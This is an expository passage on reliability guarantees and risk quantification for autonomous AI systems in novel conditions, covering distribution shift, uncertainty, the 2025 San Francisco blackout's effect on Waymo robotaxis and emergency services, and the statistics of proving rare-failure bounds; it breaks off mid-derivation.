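# Reliability guarantees and risk quantification for autonomous AI systems in novel conditions

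## What is a reliability guarantee, and what makes a condition novel?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts with little or no human supervision, such as a driverless car or software that picks which ambulance to send to an emergency call. When a mistake by such a system can kill someone, the people who build, buy and license it want to know in advance how often it will fail. A reliability guarantee is a claim about the system's behaviour that follows, with certainty or with a stated probability, from stated assumptions. Engineers have worked out such claims for aircraft and nuclear plants for decades. The assumptions are harder to state when a system uses machine learning, in which software gets its behaviour from example data instead of rules that a programmer wrote, and they are harder to keep true when the system operates on open roads or across a whole city.

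### Reliability and risk

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require, for a stated time or number of demands, in stated conditions. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, point out that no standard definition exists. They give one for technical systems, which refers to performance under specified conditions, and one for AI, which refers to consistent performance under varying conditions. They see the main difference as what counts as performance. The difference in conditions looks at least as important, because an engineer who specifies the conditions can test in them, while "varying conditions" sets no obvious limit on what to test.

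Two measures of reliability are common, and *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) gives an example of each. The first is the failure rate per hour, used for systems that operate continuously. Flight-control software in airliners must meet a rule that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the whole service life of an aircraft type, which engineers usually translate as a probability of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per hour. Systems that act only when called on are instead measured by their probability of failure per demand. For some nuclear protection systems, which step in when a reactor drifts into a dangerous state, the requirement is 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 demands.

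The risk implied by such figures depends on how much the system is used. If each demand fails independently with probability p, the chance of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a constant hourly failure rate λ, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). A dispatch centre that takes 1,000 calls a day, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per call, should expect a failure about every ten days.

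Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies to software because nobody knows which inputs a program will receive next, or which of them will trigger a fault. This is true even though a program that fails once on a given input will fail on that input every time.

Reliability also depends on how predictable and how severe a system's errors are, which an average doesn't show. For example, two dispatch systems might each handle 99% of calls correctly. One makes all its errors on calls from a new housing estate that is missing from its map, and each error delays help by a few minutes. The other makes errors at random and occasionally closes a call without sending anyone. A supervisor can assign a human to calls from the estate, but can't do the same for random errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents.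 It keeps the severity of failures out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

Severity brings in risk. In the definition that Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad are the consequences if it does? The answer is a list of triplets (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), each with a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole list. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the popular formula "probability times consequence". One death every year and a thousand deaths once in a thousand years give the same product, and few ambulance services would plan for them in the same way. (The formula has proved hard to kill. Rabanser and colleagues cite Kaplan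 and Garrick for a safety score that multiplies the probability of a violation by its expected severity.)

Risk in this sense also depends on what the analyst knows. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who did not know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in was perfectly safe, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

### The parts of a guarantee

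Suppose a program handles 4,600 demands, which testers have picked to be statistically representative of real use, without a single failure. By Littlewood and Strigini's figures an engineer can then state with 99% confidence that the program fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. The claim is the bound, one in 1,000. The confidence level of 99% describes the test: a program that really did fail once in 1,000 demands would get through 4,600 of them only about 1% of the time, since 0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01. Then come the assumptions. The demands must resemble those of real use and fail independently of each other, the testers must be able to recognise a failure when it happens, and the program must stay as it was. (The UK nuclear industry takes this last point seriously enough to treat any changed program as a new one, which has to demonstrate its reliability from scratch.)

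The confidence level accounts only for chance variation in the test. If the demands were unrepresentative, the 99% no longer applies, and an engineer cannot look up a lower figure to replace it.

Guarantees also differ in the form of the claim:

- A worst-case guarantee covers every case that its assumptions allow. Example: a car that keeps a certain gap never hits the car ahead, provided that its own brakes work and the car ahead brakes no harder than a stated limit.
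- A probabilistic guarantee allows failures and bounds their chance, as in the test with 4,600 demands.
- A long-run average guarantee bounds the share of failures over a long stretch of operation. Example: over a year, 90% of ambulances arrive within the predicted interval.

It is easy to read too much into the long-run average, which allows misses to be concentrated in a short period. A centre with 100,000 calls a year can miss the interval on 10,000 of them, all in the one week of a flood, and still meet its 90% average.

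Nearly every guarantee assumes that the system will stay within its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work, such as particular roads, amounts of rain and speeds. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that nobody can assume safety guarantees hold outside this domain, and that in a complex environment it is hard even to tell when a system has left it. Nearly every guarantee also assumes an operational profile, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. Littlewood and Strigini call it the usage profile, and they warn that a component with an excellent record in one system may do worse in another because the new system uses it differently.

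### Four kinds of novelty

Researchers disagree about what a condition must differ from to count as novel. *NovPhy* (2023) reports that a programme on AI in open environments run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, defined novel situations as those that violate the implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the world. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) instead defines novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has experienced, so that researchers can compare agents on the same change. For a reliability guarantee, it is natural to call a condition novel when the evidence for the system's reliability does not cover it, whether or not somebody could have foreseen it. By this definition, snow in January is foreseeable but still novel for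 a car that nobody has tested in snow.

Statisticians approach the matter through distribution shift, a difference between the statistical pattern of the data that developers used to build or test a system and that of the data it meets in use. Write x for an input, such as the record of an emergency call, and y for the right answer, such as the hospital the patient should go to. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, and Hodge and colleagues both list three types:

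- covariate shift, in which the frequencies of inputs p(x) change while the right answer for each input, p(y|x), stays put;
- label shift, in which the frequencies of answers p(y) change while the inputs that go with each answer do not;
- concept shift, in which p(y|x) itself changes.

A division into four kinds suits users of guarantees better than these three types. Covariate shift covers both familiar inputs that have become more common and inputs that never appeared before, and an analyst can do far more about the familiar ones. None of the three types directly describes a change in the effects of the system's own actions.

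The mildest kind of novelty is a change in the proportions of familiar situations. Suppose a dispatch system mishandles 1 in 10,000 routine calls and 1 in 100 calls about accidents with many casualties. If such accidents make up 0.1% of calls, the overall failure probability is 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.1 in 10,000. If a disaster raises their share to 20%, the failure probability rises to about 21 in 10,000, roughly 19 times higher. Only the operational profile has changed; the software and its failure rate on each type of call are the same. An analyst who knows those rates can recalculate the overall probability for the new proportions.

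A shift is harder to notice when the inputs stay the same and only the correct answers change. Suppose a hospital closes its stroke unit. Callers describe strokes as they did the week before, from the same streets, but ambulances should now take the patients across town. Nobody can detect this by inspecting the calls, so someone has to check what happens to the patients or tell the system about the closure.

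A condition can also be novel because the model has never seen the input. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads that meets a Chinese sign. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution, meaning that it would rarely or never occur in data distributed like the training or test data. An out-of-distribution input can still lie inside the operational design domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is one the designers have promised to handle, yet the model may never have learned it. Unseen inputs also need to be kept separate from changes in the right answer. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the two datasets do not cover the same inputs. If a sign has no earlier answer on record, it makes little sense to ask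 how much its answer has changed.

The last kind of novel condition is a change in how the world works that nobody listed. Dispatch software needs to assume how long each ambulance stays busy. Suppose the hospitals fill up and crews begin to queue outside with their patients. The calls and the map look normal, but sending an ambulance now takes it out of service for five hours instead of one, and the software has no field for the queue. A change in tyre friction, an example from Hodge and colleagues, is similar because the same braking command now stops the car later. Molineaux and colleagues distinguish such changes in an environment's dynamics from changes in the process that generates scenarios, and they note that novelty can arise without any change in the set of possible observations.

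Kaplan and Garrick proposed accounting for scenarios nobody has thought of by adding an "other" category to the list and estimating its probability from the fact that nothing in it has happened so far. This is better than leaving the category out, but the evidence comes from past conditions, so it is least useful when conditions have changed.

Real events combine different kinds of shift. Hodge and colleagues classify a US car imported to the UK as a case of covariate shift because the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ, but the rule to keep left also changes the right answer on a stretch of road that looks familiar. A citywide power cut, such as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, makes dark traffic signals normal rather than rare and may also change how other drivers behave.

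### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the observer's lack of knowledge. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with wind on a building. The wind varies, and collecting more data doesn't reduce that variation. An engineer estimates the variation from a limited record, and a longer record improves the estimate.

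Their worked example shows how this affects a failure probability. A structure's strength has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and its load has mean 20 and standard deviation 4. Both follow a normal distribution, and the structure fails when the load exceeds the strength. The failure probability is Φ(−30/√(10² + 4²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, or about 0.0027. That number accounts only for randomness and assumes the engineer knows the means and standard deviations exactly. If the true mean load were 25, the same formula would give about 0.010, nearly four times as much. The result should therefore be a range of failure probabilities, or a distribution over them. Kaplan and Garrick also wanted statements of this form, in which an analyst could say she is 90% confident that the frequency of some level of damage is no larger than a given value. The 90% describes her knowledge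 of that frequency, which is itself a property of the world.

The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on who is modelling. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) adds that the distinction is clear only within a given model. For example, ambulance travel times look much less random to a dispatcher with live traffic data than to one with only a street map.

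The textbook rule is that data reduce only the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this rule needs a qualification, which matters a great deal for novel conditions. For example, a system might face two regions of inputs, A and B. The answers in A are fair coin flips, while a hidden switch that has no influence on A fixes every answer in B. All the training data come from A. Uncertainty about B is purely lack of knowledge, because anyone who knew the switch's setting would have none. Yet one example from B would remove that uncertainty, while a billion more from A would not reduce it. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: randomness, ignorance that more of the same data will remove, and ignorance that only data from elsewhere will remove.

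A small amount of data from B reduces the uncertainty, but slowly. In a version of the construction with some noise in B's answers, if one call in 100,000 comes from B, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains after 50,000 calls. The example is artificial, and in practice familiar cases usually provide some information about unfamiliar ones, but how much they provide is itself an assumption. A long record without failures on ordinary days may be very weak evidence of how a system will perform during an earthquake.

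### Which assumption breaks

To judge any method that claims to bound failures, we need to know which of its assumptions each kind of novelty breaks. The test with 4,600 demands is a simple example. New proportions break the assumption that the demands were representative, though testers who recorded the results by type of demand can recalculate, at least for types they tested often enough. When the right answers change, some of the 4,600 successes would now count as failures, so the testers have to re-mark them. The test contains no results on unseen inputs, so there is nothing to recalculate or re-mark. When the world itself works differently, the testers may not even learn that they have a problem, because the program will pass if they rerun all 4,600 demands in a simulator that still has the old tyre friction or the old hospital queues.

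## What happens when autonomous systems meet real emergencies?

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals there went dark. Driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, an Alphabet company, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and some stayed long enough to delay an ambulance and fire crews. The event is unusually well documented because Waymo and the city both filed answers to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers.

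### The evening of 20 December 2025

Waymo (2026) told the commission that its cars treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and takes a turn. In some cases the software also sends remote assistance staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The car waits until someone answers, which usually happens promptly.

The first traffic signals went dark at about noon. Pacific Gas and Electric, the local utility, said the main outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests from the cars began to climb well above the usual level, and staff took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, on streets that were already congested. At about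 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and logged 1,593 "stoppage events", about two per car. The CPUC defines these as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, at least 63 cases by SFCTA's count.

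Waymo cautioned against reading the 1,593 stops as a measure of its effect on traffic, because some had other causes, such as erratic drivers, congestion from the outage or an ordinary wait behind a stationary vehicle. It added that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. These are fair points, but the 96% figure is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't distinguish a car that moved off after three minutes from one that moved off after forty. SFCTA reported that Waymo's representatives declined to say at a city hearing in March 2026 how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

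### What the city recorded

The city's account comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments. It identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a fifth of the reports mentioned emergency services, and a quarter mentioned more than one car. In seven of them, a stationary Waymo blocked a public transit vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes.

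Fire department dispatch records contain three cases in which a Waymo got in the way:

- At 2:18 pm dispatchers sent firefighters to the burning substation. The first crew arrived two minutes later, found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it so that other units could get in.
- At 5:14 pm dispatchers sent an ambulance towards Natoma Street and 7th Street, and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 pm to have the car moved, and at 5:55 pm they called again to ask when a field team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
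- At 5:32 pm dispatchers sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue and told the robotaxi companies to keep their cars away. The first unit got there in four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another. A dispatcher who had called the hotline to get it removed was still on hold at 5:53 pm.

The first of these cases came almost three hours before the surge in requests. A fire crew would probably describe the early afternoon differently than Waymo did, but Waymo's statement was about dark signals, so this case doesn't contradict it.

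The hotline exists so that emergency services can reach Waymo quickly. Between roughly 3 pm and 8 pm, dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. That day, the 911 centre received 3,978 calls, about 40% more than average, and the fire department's calls for service were 58% above average. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes a message about a car blocking a fire truck, sent at 5:46 pm, nine minutes before Waymo suspended its service. Lightsource suggested that Waymo may have acted because of the mayor's requests rather than on its own initiative. Waymo's filing attributes the decision to conditions on the street.

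Suspending the service did not clear the streets, and SFMTA received most of its reports after the suspension, between 6 pm and 8 pm. A company can stop taking bookings immediately, but it then has to get hundreds of cars through the same dark junctions to a parking space or depot. Waymo had started calling cars back at about 3 pm because its own facilities had also lost power.

The city acknowledged that most of the additional 911 calls had nothing to do with driverless cars, and that the harm from stranded cars is difficult to separate from the harm from the outage. SFMTA also thinks its figures are too low, since bus drivers and firefighters in an emergency put their work ahead of filling in reports. The number of incidents is therefore a weak basis for any failure rate. The three cases with recorded times are better evidence. They show that the cars delayed emergency crews, though SFMTA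 did not report what happened to the ambulance's patient.

### Why a fallback that is safe for one car failed for a fleet

A fallback is the simpler behaviour a system adopts when it cannot continue safely. For a single car that is unsure about a junction, stopping to ask a human is a sensible fallback, because the car is stationary while it waits and a person with better judgement will answer within seconds. But the safety of this fallback depends on that person being free, and therefore on how many other cars need help. During a blackout, the cars all become unsure at about the same time, so there may not be enough people to answer them quickly.

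A queueing calculation shows how quickly this can go wrong. The numbers are invented, because Waymo declined at the March hearing to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars. Suppose ten people answer requests and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer C = 20 requests per minute. On an ordinary day each car sends one request an hour, so a fleet of 500 cars produces about 8 requests per minute and the staff are idle more than half the time.

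Suppose that in a blackout each moving car meets a dark signal every five minutes and sends a request at one in four of them. Each moving car then sends r = 1/20 of a request per minute, so a fleet of N = 500 moving cars sends 25 per minute. The staff can answer only C = 20 per minute, so cars start to wait at junctions. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the number waiting stops growing when the remaining moving cars send exactly as many requests as the staff can answer. At that point, C/r = 400 cars are moving and N − C/r = 100 are waiting, and each waits 100/20 = 5 minutes for an answer.

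| Fleet size (invented) | Requests per minute, ordinary day | Requests per minute, blackout | Cars standing still | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 6 | 17.5 | few | under a minute or so |
| 500 | 8 | 25 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 | 50 | 600 | 30 minutes |

On an ordinary day, ten people are enough for all three fleets. In a blackout, they are enough for 350 cars, but with 1,000 cars, more than half the fleet blocks the road. An operator that got through a blackout with 350 cars would have real evidence that its fallback worked, but that evidence would be worth little once the fleet grew to 1,000, even if the software in each car stayed the same.

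The request rate per moving car was probably higher than in this sketch, because stopped cars block other cars and drivers around them behave oddly, so the cars still moving run into more ambiguous situations. If the rate doubles, a fleet of 500 has only 200 cars moving and 300 stopped, and the wait rises to 15 minutes.

The calculation also shows why a human driver in each car makes such a difference. Elon Musk posted that the outage did not affect Tesla's robotaxis, but Smart Cities Dive pointed out that those cars had human drivers on board. Each driver could decide what to do at a junction without waiting for anyone else. Musk's post is therefore little evidence of how Tesla's software would have coped alone.

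Remote assistance was only one of several fallbacks. If it failed, Waymo could send a field team to retrieve the car, emergency crews could call the hotline, and the company could bring the fleet back to its depots. The outage interfered with each of these. Field teams had to travel on congested streets, the hotline was overloaded and the depots had lost power. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, the failure of several components or copies at once from a single cause, and a risk analyst who multiplied the small failure probabilities of the separate fallbacks would have got a very reassuring and very wrong answer. (There are methods for putting numbers on common causes, which a later section covers.)

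### Novel or foreseeable?

Waymo told the commission that the combination of circumstances had "presented a novel challenge" for its fleet, and that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its proceeding. It argued that its cars had recognised inactive signals correctly in the vast majority of cases. The company said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, cars would have got through roughly three out of four without a long stop. Many stops had other causes, so the true share was probably higher.

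Philip Koopman, an expert in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure "entirely foreseeable" in a post that Smart Cities Dive quoted. SFMTA made the same argument for the city. It wrote that everybody knows power cuts, earthquakes and other disasters will happen, whether companies call them "long tail events", "edge cases" or "novel challenges". San Francisco has been preparing for years for another major earthquake, which it expects to bring gas leaks, fires and broken roads.

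There had also been specific warnings. On 8 June 2025, while the city's emergency operations centre was active, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, spent 38 minutes on the line and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text. According to Fortune (2025), the city's transport and fire chiefs had flagged dozens of reports of robotaxis stopping and blocking traffic before an earlier CPUC approval. In October 2025, a paper co-written by law professor Matthew Wansley proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies, to test whether they can cope before a real one happens.

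The two sides are partly answering different questions. The blackout was novel in the sense that matters for a guarantee, because Waymo's evidence did not cover it. The company had evidence about cars meeting isolated dark signals, but evidently little about hundreds of cars meeting them all evening. The city still has the better case on whether the event was foreseeable. Waymo told Reuters that it had set up its confirmation process during early deployment and was now refining it to match its current scale. The company knew the size of its fleet and how many people it employed to answer requests, so it could have done the calculation above with real numbers.

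In Waymo's defense, it is easier to foresee a blackout than to foresee which part of the system it will break. An engineer planning for dark signals might well have worried about cars driving into cross traffic and spent months testing for that. The confirmation request looks like a precaution against that danger, and by the available accounts it failed while the cars themselves drove reasonably well.

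### What happened after the fixes

Waymo made two changes that affect the queue. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can react sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. In the calculation with 500 cars, if each car sent a request at one dark signal in eight instead of one in four, the load would fall to 12.5 requests per minute, well within what the staff can handle. However, cars now cross more dark junctions without a human check. Whether that is safe depends on how often the check used to catch a mistake, a figure Waymo did not include in its filing.

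Both changes address dark signals. On 4 July 2026 Waymos jammed the roads around the Presidio, near the Golden Gate Bridge, after a fireworks display. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home* describes cars in long lines and stuck in a roundabout, and a number that ran out of battery and had to be towed. Waymo said unplanned road closures had contributed. The signals were working this time, but again many cars had trouble in one place at once and needed help from people on site. Two weeks later the mayor asked the state for standards on how robotaxis behave in major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November 2026 several Waymos stalled when heavy rain flooded San Francisco's streets, up to three feet deep in places, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic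 as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

In other incidents, a single car's software handled a scene badly. During a deadly shooting in Austin, a Waymo sat in the road in front of an ambulance until an officer got into the car and drove it away. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* quotes the county's emergency medical chief as saying that crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the car had affected any patient's outcome. In Phoenix on 20 November 2026, a Waymo crossed police tape at a crash scene. According to the company's account in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, an officer had strung the tape from a pole to his car while the Waymo was waiting to turn, and the Waymo inched forward after the tape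 came loose and fell. A test programme that includes police tape could easily omit the case where the tape falls down.

Fast Company, a business magazine, reviewed hundreds of pages of public records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix in late 2026. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary, gives the main findings. San Francisco's bus drivers had recorded more than 100 problems with Waymos, and the city's emergency management department was logging dozens of incidents a month. Austin police described cars that failed to recognise funeral processions and drove into areas that officers had closed. San Francisco's city hall had concluded that robotaxis work well in normal conditions but fail in unusual ones, and it now uses geofences, or virtual boundaries, to keep them away from large events. Futurism's *Beta Tested*, which also covers Fast Company's investigation,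 reports that calls from the city's transport controllers to Waymo took about 20 minutes on average.

These records list complaints but don't give a rate. Waymo's fleet grew from about 2,500 cars to more than 4,000 in the year after the blackout, so incidents would have risen even if each car had become somewhat more reliable. To calculate a rate, an analyst would need to know how often the cars met a police cordon or a fire engine and how many of those encounters went well. In an opinion piece, *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, the transport campaigner Hatlestad (2026) complains that Waymo still redacts where its cars stop and for how long in its reports to the state.

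Waymo usually answers its critics by citing its crash record. The company claims that its cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers, as reported in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* (Dnistran), which covers California's decision to bar the cars from freeways after they drove into construction zones. Even if the figure is right, it is an average dominated by ordinary days, and it counts only harm from crashes. If a stationary car keeps an ambulance from a patient for 40 minutes, the statistic doesn't include the delay. It is quite possible that robotaxis save lives overall and also make a city's worst days worse. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports on a CNN investigation that came to a similar view.

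### Trials of AI in emergency calls and triage

Robotaxis get in the way of emergency work, but other systems take part in it, and some of those have better evidence behind them than incident reports. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (Blomberg et al., 2021) reports the best-known trial, which took place in Copenhagen. Software analysed emergency calls to detect cardiac arrests, in which every minute without resuscitation lowers the patient's chance of survival. When the software flagged a possible arrest, the trial randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

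The software processed 169,049 calls between September 2018 and December 2019 and flagged 5,242 of them, of which 654 were cardiac arrests. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 93.1% of these arrests (296 of 318), and dispatchers who didn't see it recognised 90.5% (304 of 336), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The software alone was more sensitive than the dispatchers alone, but its alerts did not clearly improve the dispatchers' recognition. A developer who had tested only the software would therefore have expected a better result.

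The trial provides little evidence about unusual events. It ran during sixteen months of ordinary service and ended just before the COVID-19 pandemic, so it includes no calls from a period when breathlessness and fever had suddenly become common. About seven in eight alerts were false alarms, and each one takes some of a dispatcher's attention. That may be acceptable on a quiet day, but dispatchers have less attention to spare on a day with 40% more calls than usual.

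The DARPA Triage Challenge is a competition in which teams send drones and ground robots into mock disasters to find casualties and assess their injuries before medics reach them. Actors and mannequins serve as the casualties, and the organisers add darkness, dust and noise to interfere with the sensors. This is a much harder test than routine operation, and it lets developers see their systems fail where nobody gets hurt. A good score is evidence that a system can handle the difficulties the organisers chose, but weaker evidence that it can handle a hazard they didn't think to stage.

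## How much can testing prove about rare failures?

If a program handles 4,600 representative demands without failing, testers can claim with 99% confidence that it fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The short calculation that gives the 4,600 also gives the amount of testing needed to support a claim about much rarer failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who wants 95% confidence rules out every value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value she cannot rule out solves

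(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6 replaces −3, so a bound of one in 1,000 needs about 4,600 failure-free trials. One failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

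Testing is a practical way to demonstrate modest levels of reliability. To show that dispatch software fails on no more than one call in 10,000, testers need 30,000 calls without a failure, which a centre with 1,000 calls a day receives in a month. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the international standard IEC 61508 that uses the same arithmetic. The table requires 30,000 failure-free demands at this level, but 3 billion failure-free hours for a failure rate of one in a billion per hour.

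Road deaths are rare enough to make it hard to prove by testing that a driverless car is safe. Kalra and Paddock applied the calculation to driverless cars in a much-cited 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's fatality rate is no higher, a company needs 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, test miles without a death. Zhao, Salako and colleagues use the RAND study as their point of comparison in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

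A large fleet will have some deaths, and comparing its death rate with that of human drivers then takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, the car would have about 43 deaths and human drivers about 54. Chance typically moves a count of 43 up or down by √43, or about 6.6, so the gap of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing.

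Requirements for aircraft are stricter still. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the system runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, more than a million years, before it fails. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the average wait for the first failure is a million hours, or about 114 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating this reliability at 95% confidence would take three times as long, about 342 years, with no failures. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of fault-tolerant systems would rarely allow testing more than ten copies.

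Engineers had hoped to get around this with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that testers find and fix. Butler and Finelli tried one on a program whose failure probability per input was 0.98 after testers had removed one bug and 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough once 23 bugs had been removed. But the last bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

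### Adding other kinds of evidence

Besides testing, evidence that a system is reliable can also come from its developers' track record, a careful development process and built-in backups. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much such evidence can add to test results.

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. An analyst who initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, should give the system a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another 1,000 is therefore only one half. Even odds of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure.

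A developer's history also provides little data. If a development method has produced n successful products out of n, and the analyst had no prior opinion of the method, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%. It is also generous to count all ten as successes when the target is one failure in a billion hours, because few of them will have run long enough to show whether they meet it.

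In an invented example, the analyst combines the two. She starts 91.7% confident, from the ten earlier products, that a new one meets a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. She thinks that if it misses the target, its failure rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour. The product then runs for 100,000 hours, more than eleven years, without a failure. A product that missed the target would also do this about 90% of the time, so her confidence rises only to 92.4%.

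If she had instead feared a failure rate of one in 1,000 hours, the same test would have been enough to settle the question. Testing is good at eliminating bad systems but much less useful for telling excellent systems from merely good ones, which is the distinction that matters for the most critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining different kinds of evidence is better than relying on any one kind, but not dramatically better. An analyst who will test for only 1,000 hours and wants to end up with a median time to failure of a million hours must believe before testing that it is roughly a million hours.

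### Conservative Bayesian inference

The example above required a guess about how bad a bad product would be. In general, a Bayesian analyst has to specify a whole distribution over failure rates, and few people have evidence for all of it. When a test produces no failures, the parts she guessed can determine the answer.

With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the prior beliefs she can defend. In the driverless-car example of Zhao and colleagues, she is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the car's fatality rate is no higher than ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. This is the developer's goal, a rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Her confidence might come from checks on a simple backup system that can stop the car safely. She also accepts that no car can have a rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres burst and engines fail. She does not specify how the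 probability is distributed within these limits.

Infinitely many priors fit this description. The method finds the one that leaves the assessor least confident, after the test, that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, meaning that its rate is at most p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. If the test produces no deaths, this worst prior puts all the probability on two rates. It puts 90% exactly at ε, because a car with that rate is the least likely of the good cars to pass. It puts the other 10% just above p, because a car with that rate is the most likely to pass of those that are too dangerous.

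What remains is ordinary arithmetic. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is safe enough are at least

(0.9/0.1) × e^((p − ε)n).

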